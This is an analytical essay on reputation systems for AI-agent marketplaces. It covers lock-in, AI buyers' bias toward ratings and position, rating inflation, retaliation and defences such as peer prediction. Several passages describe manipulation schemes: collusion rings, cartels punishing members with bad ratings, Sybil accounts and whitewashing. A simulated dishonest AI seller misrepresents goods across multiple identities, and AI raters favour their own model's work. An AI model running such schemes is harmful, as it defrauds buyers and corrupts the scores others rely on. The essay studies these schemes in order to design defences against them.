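A marketplace can prevent all three problems by hiding the score from raters until they have rated. This is easier with AI evaluators than with people, because the marketplace can give the evaluator the finished work without the score. It is hard to enforce on ERC-8004, where anyone can look up earlier ratings.

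The model also assumes that new clients keep arriving whatever the score. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) drops that assumption. Its simulated users rate honestly but mostly pick items that already have high averages. One malicious reviewer then submits two ratings among 50 items, a top rating for the worst item and a bottom rating for the best. The damage was greatest when items had few earlier honest reviews, and it faded as those accumulated. Adding users who prefer low-rated items helped keep the worst item down but did less to return the best one to the top.

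Most rated agents on the public registries have only one rater each, so their scores are fragile. Two unlucky jobs would have the same effect on an agent's record as an attack with two strategic ratings.

### How AI buyers choose

Human buyers limit lock-in because they sometimes ignore the ranking and give a lower-ranked seller a chance. AI buyers may do this much less often. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared people and AI agents on the same shopping choices. A better rating shifted people's choices by 5 percentage points, a lower price by 9.4, and being listed first by 4. The same kinds of change shifted AI agents' choices much more, sometimes by 90 points or more. When ratings were equal, some agents picked the cheaper product almost every time. A market full of such agents would be much closer to the opening example than any market of people.

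*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* measured how much each product attribute affected agents' choices by varying the attributes at random across eight products. If an agent would choose a product 10% of the time, adding 0.1 stars to its rating raised this to 15% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% with GPT-4.1. Doubling the number of reviews would let the seller charge 17% to 37% more without losing sales.

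These estimates imply a heavy penalty for newcomers. Of two products with the same rating, one with 1,000 reviews would sell about 7 to 30 times as often as one with 10, depending on the model. To sell as often, the newcomer would need a rating about 0.4 stars higher, which is impossible if the established product has 4.8 out of 5. These calculations probably extend the estimates beyond the range that the experiment tested. It's reasonable for buyers to prefer a rating based on more reviews, so the penalty isn't simply a mistake.

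Review counts alone probably don't cause permanent lock-in, at least with these models. In the fitted model, one product's sales relative to another's equal the ratio of their review counts, raised to a power between 0.42 and 0.74. If every sale brought one review, an equally good newcomer would slowly catch up because the power is below 1. With GPT-4.1's figure of 0.74, a product that started with 100 reviews against its rival's 1 would still have about 3,500 when the rival reached 1,000. A power above 1 would let one product take nearly all the sales. Permanent lock-in might also occur if the marketplace listed the most-reviewed products first.

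Position affects most models' choices, but in different ways. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 was five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner, while GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column. The bias persisted when the agents received a plain data list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position barely reduced it. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between software tools with identical listings. The first-listed tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher, though Claude favoured the second.

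Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure such effects in money. They gave one of two matched products a sales claim, then raised its price until the AI buyer chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth a price increase of only 1.3%. A claim to be the best-selling model with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, and a claim to be number one with over 100,000 was worth 21.4%. With Claude Sonnet, the two stronger claims were worth only 1.8% and 8.0%. An agent that got ahead by luck could therefore charge more for the same work, or keep its price and win more jobs.

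Speed can matter more than search ranking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The leading models showed little bias towards businesses at the top of the search results. But every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and the third offer's share was often close to zero. The bias was mildest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

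Accepting the first offer does no harm if later ones are no better, but a buyer that never waits can't know whether they are. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

Magentic Marketplace had no memory of earlier deals, so it can't show lock-in directly. In a market with scores, though, an operator that paid for fast replies could win the first jobs, build the first record and keep its lead even after slower rivals matched its speed. A marketplace could remove this advantage simply by collecting offers for a few seconds and passing them on together in random order.

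Differences between models make lock-in less likely. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose among real Amazon sellers and found that they weighed ratings, review counts and price very differently. If buyers use several models, no single seller suits them all. That protection disappears if one model does most of the buying. It's unclear how well these figures apply today, since most of the experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and a single update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

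### Giving newcomers a chance

The remedies for lock-in are all forms of exploration, which means hiring an agent partly to learn how good it is. They differ in who bears the loss if the agent performs badly.

Reserved trials give each newcomer a fixed number of jobs before its score counts. If A and B each do ten jobs, B finishes ahead about 10% of the time and they tie 12% of the time. With thirty jobs each, B finishes ahead only about 3% of the time. Compared with giving B's jobs to A, the ten-job trial leads to two extra failures and the thirty-job trial to six. Since other buyers benefit from the result, Pallais's argument suggests that the marketplace should bear these losses, not the client who happens to get the newcomer.

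Giving every agent ten trials is affordable for small jobs. At one cent per trial, testing all 2.36 million agents on the public registries would cost about $236,000. Ten audits per agent at $100 each would cost about $2.4 billion, so a marketplace for audits would have to choose which agents to test, perhaps by first giving them a cheap exam on contracts with known flaws.

**Uncertainty bonuses** rank agents by an optimistic estimate of quality instead of the average. One option is to use the success rate that the agent's true rate has only a 5% chance of exceeding, given its record. After its one failure, A has an optimistic estimate of 0.78, while B, with 60 successes in 100 jobs, has 0.68, so A gets a second job. If A fails again, its estimate drops to 0.63 and B takes over. A would get a third chance once B had done about 640 jobs, because B's estimate keeps falling towards 0.60 as its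 record grows.

This gives fewer jobs to hopeless agents than fixed trials do. But an agent with no record has an estimate of 0.95 and goes straight to the top, which encourages operators to replace a bad record with a new account. The method also requires buyers to act against their own interest. The client with a $10 million contract would sensibly use a pessimistic estimate, and Cairn's shrinkage towards 0.5 similarly underrates any good newcomer.

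**Random exposure** gives every agent some work regardless of score. Agent A would need about five more jobs with typical results to overtake B. If the marketplace assigns 5% of jobs at random between the two, A gets one job in 40 and overtakes B after the marketplace has assigned about 200 jobs. With a hundred agents, each gets one job in 2,000, so A needs about 10,000 marketplace jobs to overtake B. If the leader succeeds on 80% of jobs and a randomly chosen agent on 50%, assigning 5% of jobs at random adds 1.5 failures per hundred jobs for as long as the policy runs.

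A marketplace can also spread work by shuffling its list of agents. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first of two options about 65% of the time when they were otherwise similar. If the marketplace always lists the top scorer first, this bias strengthens the leader's position. Shuffling the list instead spreads work among agents that look about equally good. Little quality is lost when the scores are close, but with a wider gap, the bias would sometimes lead a buyer to hire a clearly worse agent, so the marketplace should shuffle only agents with similar scores.

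### Records that can move between marketplaces

An operator can also be locked in to a marketplace. If its agent has 1,000 good ratings there that it cannot transfer, moving means another cold start. Based on the estimates for AI shoppers, losing the reviews alone could eliminate most of its sales. The marketplace can then raise its fees or treat the operator badly in other ways, up to the point where the operator would do better to start again elsewhere. This can happen even if the ranking is perfectly fair and the best agent is on top.

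Portable records, which other marketplaces can read and count, reduce this power. ERC-8004 makes its ratings portable by publishing them. A private marketplace has little reason to let its best agents leave with theirs. Portability also helps a good agent enter a new market without trial jobs. But an operator should have to bring the whole record, because otherwise it would bring only the good part.

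But portable records can worsen the other kind of lock-in, where an early failure shuts an agent out. Separate marketplaces are like the eight music worlds, where a song that failed in one could succeed in another. If A starts first on two separate marketplaces, it has a 16% chance on each of failing its first job and never working there again, but only a 2.5% chance of this happening on both. If the marketplaces share one record, a single early failure can shut A out of both, which raises the chance of losing both to 16%.

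A marketplace can avoid most of this by counting imported ratings at less than full weight. At one-fifth weight, A's single failure would give it a starting score of 0.45 instead of 0.33, so B would lose its lead much sooner after a few bad jobs. The score of an agent with 400 successes in 500 jobs would barely change, from 0.80 to 0.79.

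## Why do real raters give misleading ratings, alone or in collusion?

Real clients often rate work more highly than they privately think it deserves, because a bad rating hurts the seller and can cause trouble for the rater. If they do this more and more over time, they create reputation inflation, a rise in ratings without a matching rise in raters' satisfaction. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019; final version 2022) studied two marketplaces for freelance work and one each for home-sharing, short-term rentals of a durable asset, and services, and found that average ratings rose in all five. On the freelance marketplace it studied most closely, perfect scores rose from 33% to 85% of ratings in six years.

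### Better work or lower standards?

Ratings could also rise because the work got better. To tell the two explanations apart, Filippas and colleagues found several other measures of how satisfied the same clients were.

In April 2013, a labor marketplace began asking employers privately whether they would hire the worker again, and promised that neither the worker nor future employers would see the answer. About 15% said "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave at least four stars. Employers almost never gave a low public rating to a worker they privately said they would hire again. From June 2014 to February 2015, average private ratings fell while average public ratings for the same contracts rose slightly.

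Written comments gave a longer record. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the comment, then applied it to later ones. Average ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the model predicted an average of only 4.25 for the later comments. By this estimate, lower standards account for about 68% of the rise. Training on a larger sample from later years reduced the estimate to 57%. They also compared reviews from 2008 and 2015 that contained identical sentences, such as "would not recommend", and found that ratings were 0.11 stars higher in 2015, about half of the total rise between those years.

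These percentages are rough. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), put the share at 35–45%. Comments capture satisfaction imperfectly, so a real improvement might raise star ratings more than it changed the comments. But if written praise became inflated too, the method would understate the problem. The private ratings are better evidence that standards fell, though they cover less than a year. For the other four marketplaces, the study shows that ratings rose but not why.

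### Why raters are lenient

In March 2015 the freelance marketplace started publishing the average of each worker's private ratings, which it updated only after every five new ratings so that workers could not tell who had given which score. The ratings began to rise anyway, while the comments changed little. Filippas and colleagues calculated that at this rate the average would reach the top of the ten-point scale in about seven years.

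Anonymity should have removed most of the raters' fear of an angry worker, but they still knew that a low score would damage someone's livelihood. Filippas and colleagues conclude that guilt is an important cause of misleading ratings. This is a problem for reputation systems because the power to harm a seller, which makes raters feel guilty, also makes their ratings useful.

In their model, an employer reports bad work only if the benefit of being honest exceeds the employer's share of the harm to the worker. That harm depends on what other raters do. Suppose half the agents on a market satisfy 90% of their clients and half satisfy 50%, and buyers see only an agent's latest rating. If everyone reports honestly, a buyer expects a 76% success rate after a good rating and 57% after a bad one, a difference of 19 percentage points. If almost nobody reports failures, the expected rate after a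 good rating is only 70%, while the rate after a bad one is still 57%, so the difference shrinks to 13 points.

If raters were willing to impose a loss of up to 15 points, they would settle on reporting about 37% of failures. The market's recorded success rate would then be 89%, although the true rate is 70%.

In this model, which has only two possible ratings, leniency limits itself. That doesn't quite fit Filippas and colleagues' explanation for why scores keep rising, which is that a given low score does more harm as low scores become rarer. Their explanation needs a finer scale, on which four stars can go from being a good rating to a bad one within a few years.

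Guilt can't be the full explanation either. *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market* (Janssen and Ribar, 2025) studied more than five million reviews on Vivino, a wine site where raters have much less reason to worry about hurting a particular person. The average rating still rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the rating predicted from the reviews' text stayed at about 3.76. Reviewers with many followers raised their ratings more than others did. But the data contain at most the 100 latest reviews of each wine, so the older reviews come mostly from wines that few people review, which may account for some of the change.

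Inflated ratings can still be informative if buyers know how to read them. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) used a model calibrated to eBay, where nearly all ratings are positive, and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. But most rated agents on the public registries have only one rater, and a buyer can't learn much from one perfect score when nearly every rated agent has one.

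### When 4.9 is better than 5.0

A perfect score can be a worse sign than a near-perfect one. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models a marketplace that gives sellers with the top score a large bonus, such as better placement. Sellers can pay to raise their scores, for example by buying reviews.

Take 100 sellers whose honest scores would be as follows.

| Honest score | Sellers | Good sellers | Share good |
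|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 4.9 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 4.5 | 60 | 24 | 40% |

If half the sellers in each of the lower groups buy their way to 5.0, and good and bad sellers are equally likely to do so, the top group grows to 60 sellers, of whom 38 (63%) are good. Of the ten sellers left at 4.9, 80% are still good. A buyer who knows this should prefer 4.9, but few sellers are left there. Nguyen proves that once the bonus passes a certain size, increasing it further makes the scores as a whole less informative, even though buyers fully understand what is happening.

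The result depends on good and bad sellers with the same honest score being equally likely to cheat. If bad sellers were more likely to cheat, the 4.9 group would get better as they left it, and if good sellers were, it would get worse. The model also leaves out review counts, which would help a buyer tell whether a 5.0 came from three clients or three thousand.

### Retaliation and returned favours

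When buyers and sellers rate each other, a client may also withhold a bad rating for fear of getting one back. Until 2007, eBay published every rating immediately, so the second party to rate could react to the first. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from that period. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. Both rated in 64% of trades, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently.

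The two ratings had a correlation of 0.88 when the seller rated second, compared with 0.35 when the buyer did. When both ratings were bad, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a bad rating with another typically did so in less than a day. Some of this was probably anger, but retaliation could also discourage complaints from future buyers, who could see it in the seller's history. And because eBay let the two sides withdraw their ratings by mutual agreement, a seller who retaliated could offer to withdraw the bad rating if the buyer did the same.

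Reciprocity had a useful side too. Sellers often offered a good rating in return for one, which got satisfactory trades onto the record.

A marketplace can prevent direct retaliation by hiding each party's rating until both have rated or a deadline has passed. When the software marketplace RentACoder did this in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but average ratings did not change significantly and programmers received fewer ratings. On eBay's Brazilian site, which also hid ratings, buyers complained in 18.7% of their ratings, against 1.4% on the American site. Bolton and colleagues caution that differences in local norms or postal services may explain some of that gap.

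In a randomised experiment, Airbnb hid reviews until both the guest and the host had written one. Holtz and Fradkin (2020) found in *Tit for Tat?* that this cut guests' one-star ratings of hosts by 31%, because fewer guests retaliated against critical hosts. Guests also wrote negative comments 12% more often. But their average rating fell by only 0.25%, about a hundredth of a star, so fear of retaliation seems to explain only a little of why Airbnb ratings are so high. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) found in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* that the change did not reduce adverse selection, meaning guests were no better at avoiding poor listings.

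Removing the threat of retaliation made more difference on eBay, which stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings in May 2008. In *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan found that the quality of trades improved afterwards, and they attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or losing market share. In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) also found that buyers became more satisfied when eBay reduced strategic bias in their ratings. But they found no increase in the number of sellers leaving, which suggests that sellers improved their service. The two explanations are partly compatible, because a weak seller can lose business without leaving eBay.

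AI agents that trade with each other under ERC-8004 face much the same risk of retaliatory ratings as eBay users did before 2007. Ratings are public at once, and if the client is also a registered agent, the seller's operator can rate it in return. Software could do this within seconds. To prevent retaliation, each side could first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its rating, then reveal the rating only when both fingerprints were on record. A party that disliked the other's rating might still refuse to reveal its own, so both would also need to put down a deposit that they would lose by refusing.

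### Clients who stay silent

Many unhappy clients leave no rating rather than a false one. On the freelance marketplace, Filippas and colleagues found that employers who gave bad private ratings were far more likely to leave no public rating. For eBay, Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions, many times the share of bad ratings.

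One remedy is to count a missing rating as mild evidence against the seller. Chicago Booth describes a measure by Nosko and Tadelis called "effective percent positive", which divides a seller's positive ratings by all its transactions, not just the rated ones. If a seller has 60 positive ratings, one negative rating and 39 clients who left no rating, 98.4% of its ratings are positive, but its effective score is 60%. A seller with 80 positive ratings, two negative ratings and 18 clients who left no rating has a slightly lower percentage of positive ratings, 97.6%, but a higher effective score of 80%.

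A marketplace that handles payments could easily compute this measure for agents. But an AI client may leave no rating simply because nobody programmed it to leave one. The measure would be fair only if it compared each client's silence with how often that client usually leaves ratings.

Marketplaces can also ask clients who haven't left a rating to do so, or pay them for one. In an experiment from 2014 to 2016, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to guests who had stayed at a listing with no reviews and had not yet reviewed it. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) reports that the review rate rose from 24% to 37% and the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. If the coupon didn't change the ratings of guests who would have reviewed anyway, the extra reviews averaged about 4.28 stars.

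Those more critical reviews didn't help later guests. Sellers' revenue did not change detectably, complaints did not fall, and by some measures matches got slightly worse. Most of these listings would soon have received other reviews anyway. Airbnb also rounded averages to the nearest half star and showed them only after three ratings, which hid most of the new information. Guests paid to leave a review had worse stays than unpaid reviewers who gave the same star rating, so the coupon seems to have brought in some lenient raters.

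On the video game store Steam, a request for reviews made ratings more positive, the opposite of its effect on Airbnb. In October 2019 Steam began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, used 21.6 million reviews of 315 games to compare those written just before and just after the three-hour mark. The number of reviews just after the mark was 4.25 times the number just before it, and the share of positive ones rose by an extra 6.6 percentage points. The effects probably differ because people who dislike a game tend to quit before three hours and so never get the request, whereas Airbnb's guests had all finished their stay.

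The new reviews also made the score slower to show that a game had got worse. Chen and colleagues used reviews from the first two hours of play as an early sign of change. Before the request, 73% of a month's movement in those early reviews also appeared in reviews from just after the three-hour mark, compared with 18% afterwards. A label with fixed boundaries, like Steam's "mostly positive", would have responded to 12% of downturns instead of 42%. For reviews from just before the mark, the label's response hardly changed.

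Part of this is arithmetic, because a small percentage change in the ratio of praise to complaints moves a score of 95% less than a quarter as far as a score of 70%. The reviews still contained about as much information as before, because there were so many more of them. When developers admitted that something had gone wrong, the overall score fell by 2.9 points, compared with 1.0 point before the request. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms recalibrate their labels when they start asking for reviews. A marketplace for agents should do the same, since an operator can change an agent's model at any time and buyers need to notice if the work gets worse.

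### Collusion between distinct parties

Raters can also agree to give misleading ratings. In the cases covered here, the raters are separate parties that really deal with each other, unlike fake accounts, which one operator controls.

**Mutual praise** is well documented in a mild form. eBay users have exchanged good ratings, and Filippas and colleagues report that 20% of employers surveyed by the freelance marketplace had felt pressure to leave a more positive rating. But the evidence for organised rings among AI agents comes mostly from simulated attacks like those on TrustFlow.

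A collusion ring would be cheap to run. Two operators could have their agents hire each other for 50 one-cent jobs each. The payments cancel out, so they lose only the transaction fees. If one of the agents had succeeded in 6 of 10 earlier jobs, its Beta score would rise from 0.58 to 0.92. The ring would also be hard to detect, because every rating would come with a genuine receipt. Giving expensive jobs more weight wouldn't help much, because large payments cancel out just as well. A marketplace could limit how much any one client can add to a score, which would force the ring to recruit more members.

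The evidence for **threats of bad ratings** is only anecdotal. Bolton and colleagues collected reports of eBay buyers who blackmailed sellers over feedback, but they considered buyer misconduct less serious than seller misconduct. The threat works best against newcomers. One bad rating would cut the Beta score of an agent with four successes in four jobs from 0.83 to 0.71, but would barely change the score of an agent with 400 successes in 400 jobs. An operator with a new agent may well prefer refunding an unreasonable client to risking a bad rating.

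**A cartel could use bad ratings to punish a member that undercuts it**, though this is not a documented practice. Suppose the operators of five auditing agents agree to charge $15 for an audit that costs $10, and one of them secretly charges $12. A cartel would normally respond by cutting prices, which is expensive for every member, whereas bad ratings cost almost nothing. If the undercutter's agent has 20 successes in 20 jobs and the other four members each leave it five bad ratings, its Beta score falls from 0.95 to 0.50. A public registry would help the cartel, because each member could check that the others had left their bad ratings. The victim could expose the scheme by showing that the bad ratings all came from competitors, but only if the registry revealed who operated the agents that left them.

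### Bias among AI raters

AI raters could distort scores without colluding if they prefer work from their own model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They thought their data too limited to settle whether models favour their own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They trained models to recognise their own writing, and as the models got better at this, their preference for that writing grew.

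These experiments used older models and tested answers and summaries, not paid jobs. This bias, like the influence of displayed scores, should matter more for audit reports than for bug fixes that a test suite can check.

The effect on a market would depend on how many evaluators use the same model. Suppose each evaluator adds 0.05 to the score of any agent that shares its model. If 60% of evaluators use model X and 40% use model Y, agents on X gain 0.03 on average and agents on Y gain 0.02, a gap of only 0.01. If 90% use X, the gap is 0.04, enough to decide many close contests. Operators would then have a reason to switch to X, and if some of them also ran evaluators, the gap could grow. A marketplace can measure the bias by having evaluators built on different models rate the same work.

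In the 2025 RepuNet experiments, language-model agents judged one another from direct dealings and gossip, then chose whom to keep dealing with. Cooperative agents formed clusters and isolated the exploitative ones. The agents also preferred to share good gossip over bad, which resembles the leniency of human raters.

This evidence that gossip can support cooperation is encouraging, but it comes only from small simulated games. In a real market, gossip would also make it hard to count evidence correctly. If three agents repeat one client's praise, a buyer that treats each message as independent will count one good job as four.

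### Paying raters for informative reports

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005 as a way to pay raters to report what they saw, even when nobody can check the work. Jurca and Faltings (2007) explain in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* that the payment depends on a client's own report and on the report of another client of the same seller. The method relies on a client's experience changing what that client should expect others to report.

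In the market where half the agents satisfy 90% of clients and half satisfy 50%, a satisfied client should expect another client of the same agent to be satisfied with probability 0.76, and a dissatisfied client should expect it with probability 0.57. The marketplace treats each client's report as a forecast of the other client's satisfaction, with the matching probability, and pays the reporting client one dollar minus the forecast's squared error.

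| Client's report | If the other client reports "good" | If the other client reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | $0.94 | $0.43 |
| "bad" | $0.81 | $0.68 |

If the other client is honest, a dissatisfied client expects about 75 cents for reporting "bad" and 72 cents for reporting "good". A satisfied client expects about 82 cents for "good" and 78 cents for "bad". Honesty pays about 3.6 cents more in both cases, which may be enough for an AI client with no stake in the rating. To outweigh a $5 gain from lying, the marketplace would have to multiply the payments by nearly 140, and a client's reward would then vary by up to $71 depending on the other client's report. Jurca and Faltings describe later versions that cut the cost by comparing each report with several others.

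The main objection is that raters can earn more by ignoring the work. If everyone always reports "good", everyone gets 94 cents, while honest raters get about 80 cents on average. Nobody gains by being the only one to report "bad", because that pays only 81 cents. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested a related scheme with people in *Trick or Treat*. Participants learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, but most were honest when their pay did not depend on others' reports.

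One remedy, which Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013, is to compare raters' reports across several jobs. Two raters each earn a point if they agree about an agent they have both hired, and lose a point if their reports on two different agents match. Raters who always say "good" gain one point and lose one, so they end up with zero. In the example market, honest raters agree about the same agent 66% of the time and match on different agents 58% of the time, so they earn 0.08 points on average.

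But raters can still coordinate on something that differs between agents and takes no effort to observe. If half the agents have names beginning with A to M, raters who all report "good" for those agents and "bad" for the rest earn 0.5 points. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) show in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem is unavoidable when raters can coordinate on such easily observed signals. They recommend having a trusted evaluator check a random sample of jobs and rewarding raters for agreeing with it, which can give stronger incentives with fewer checks than many peer prediction schemes need. The problem seems especially relevant to AI raters, since copies of one model might settle on the same signal without communicating.

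Jurca and Faltings also note that peer prediction suits hidden quality better than hidden effort. Suppose an agent usually does careful work but cheats one client. That client still expects 90% of the others to be satisfied, so under the payments in the table, the client can expect 89 cents for reporting "good" and only 80 cents for telling the truth.

One way to encourage honest ratings relies on repeat business. Before the client rates a job, the seller can admit a failure and give a refund. If the seller claims success and the client disagrees, the seller's reputation suffers and the client pays a small fine. An honest seller can keep its customers by admitting its mistakes, while a cheated client may leave for good. The fine discourages false complaints, but also true ones, and a client with no good alternative may put up with some cheating. A client that keeps complaining despite the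 fines can establish a reputation for honest reporting, and the seller then does better by treating it honestly. This could work between agents that trade every day, but it offers little help to a client that needs a single audit.

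## How can one operator fake or shed a reputation, and what makes that costly?

A collusion ring needs at least two operators who trust each other, but one operator can do much the same by having its own Sybil identities praise its agent. It can also abandon an account with a bad record and start again under a new name, which is called whitewashing. Both are easy where new accounts cost little. On the public ERC-8004 registries, funding trails linked most raters to coordinated groups.

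### Why no formula keeps fake accounts out

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that, except under unrealistic assumptions, a network with no central authority vouching for identities is always open to one operator posing as many. The network could require every account to solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, so that one computer couldn't stand in for many, but this works only if all participants have similar computing power. An operator that rents a thousand processors would pass as a thousand operators. Traupman mentions a milder hurdle, which is to require some computation or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from machines) for each new account. A CAPTCHA makes little sense in a market where the honest participants are also machines.

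Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of reputation formulas can't always stop an operator from gaining rank with fake accounts. Loiseau states the result in a set of lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016). The market is represented as a graph, with a point for each account and an arrow for each rating, and a reputation function turns this graph into scores. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, not on the accounts' names. No symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, which means that for every such function there is some market in which an operator can catch up with a higher-ranked rival by adding accounts.

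The proof idea is to copy the market. Suppose agent V ranks below agent W.

1. V's operator creates a duplicate of every account, including W, and has the duplicates rate each other exactly as the originals do.
2. The graph now consists of two identical halves. Since only the pattern counts, the duplicate of W gets the same score as W.
3. The operator owns that duplicate, so it now has an account level with W.

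Copying all 911,582 ratings that the public registries held in November would cost about $2,500 at the fees measured on Base, plus the cost of registering the accounts. An attacker would rarely need to copy that many. According to Loiseau, the theorem holds even if the operator may add only one account. This means that no symmetric formula can rule out the attack, though the attack won't necessarily work in every market.

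An average over all raters is symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages. EigenTrust isn't, because its pre-trusted members have a special position that a duplicate can't share. Flow-based scores depart further from symmetry by measuring all trust from one buyer's point of view. Each link has a limited capacity, and an agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the buyer. An operator can add any number of links between its own accounts without increasing the capacity of the links that lead in from outside.

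Dropping symmetry is necessary but not sufficient. Loiseau notes that the maximum-flow score is value-sybilproof, meaning that extra accounts can't raise an operator's own score, but not rank-sybilproof, because they can still raise its rank. Say a buyer trusts V up to 5 and W up to 1, and V trusts W up to 5. V's score is 5, and W's is 6, because W receives 1 directly and 5 through V. If V's operator moves its link to W to a second account that nobody trusts, W's score drops to 1 and V, still at 5, ranks first. PathRank, which ranks agents by the shortest chain of trust from the buyer, resists both kinds of manipulation. V is already closer to the buyer than any agent whose shortest chain runs through V, so cutting that agent off doesn't improve V's rank.

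Another option is to detect fake accounts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes SybilGuard and SybilRank, which spread trust outward from known honest members of a social network. Both assume that honest accounts are closely connected to one another and have few links to fake ones. Attacks at the edges of the network defeat some methods of this kind. I expect the assumption about links to fit social networks better than markets, where honest agents routinely deal with strangers.

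### Bought reviews, and one AI seller with many names

Sellers can fake a reputation without fake accounts by paying real customers for reviews. In a 2022 study, Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio tracked Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The reviewers bought a product, praised it and got their money back. The products' average ratings rose for a while. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products. This suggests that most of the sellers were hiding poor quality.

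Each of these reviews came from a separate person with a genuine receipt, so neither an identity check nor proof of payment would have caught them. The expense of giving away a product for every review limited the practice, but an agent that sells a digital service gives away only a little computing for each one.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market in which twelve seller accounts offer cars to twelve AI buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest AI seller runs several of the accounts and writes each one's listings in a different style. All its cars are in poor condition and worth $5,000, but it advertises them as better ones. A buyer who paid $42,500 for one, the lowest price for a car in mint condition, would lose $37,500. After each sale the buyer can vote the seller up or down, and the seller's reputation is the share of up-votes among its last ten votes.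 When the reputation of a dishonest account drops below 0.3, the seller retires the account and opens a new one, which starts at 0.8.

When three of the twelve accounts were dishonest, they took less than 5% of revenue with any of the three buyer models tested (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4). When nine were dishonest, they took 10% to 17%. That is far less than their share of the accounts, so the buyers avoided most of the bad cars. But the buyers also bought less, and bids fell from about ten per round with three dishonest accounts to six with nine. Honest sellers were therefore probably losing some sales because buyers were suspicious, in addition to those they lost to fraud.

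Buyers could have made better use of the reputation scores, which stayed close to 1 for honest accounts but fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 for dishonest ones. Karten and colleagues then told the buyers to check whether a listing's price, description and reputation were consistent. With six dishonest accounts, this cut those accounts' share of revenue by about 30%.

Much of the damage came from the starting score of 0.8, which made a new account look far better than a typical dishonest one, so the seller gained from every restart. The simulation had only three runs per setting. It also used a fixed rule for retiring accounts, so it shows how AI buyers cope with whitewashing but not how often AI sellers would resort to it unprompted.

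### What free new names cost

The obvious remedy is to give newcomers a lower starting reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines the losses this causes. In its model, traders are paired at random each period, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators gain 1 each, and two cheats gain nothing. If a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, some traders leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name.

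When names are permanent, traders can welcome newcomers and punish only those who cheated last time. Nearly everyone then cooperates and earns about 1 per period. But if traders can change names freely, one can cheat, gain 1, and return next period as a welcome newcomer. To prevent this, newcomers have to do worse than established traders by at least as much as a trader gains from cheating.

Friedman and Resnick describe a convention called paying your dues, which removes the gain from cheating and then changing names. Newcomers cooperate with established traders, who sometimes cheat them in return. If a tenth of traders leave each period, established traders need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings for this to work. A newcomer then averages −0.05 in the first period, while an established trader averages 1.06 per period. A trader who cheats and changes names gains 1 now but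 has a 90% chance of still being around to lose 1.11 next period, an expected loss of about 1 that offsets the gain.

Traders then average 0.95 per period instead of 1. Every trader bears this loss, since everyone was new once, even though nobody has done anything wrong. The loss rises with turnover, from about 1% if one trader in fifty leaves each period to 5% if one in ten does and 11% if one in five does. Turnover in markets for AI agents may well be near the upper end of this range, given how easily operators launch and drop them.

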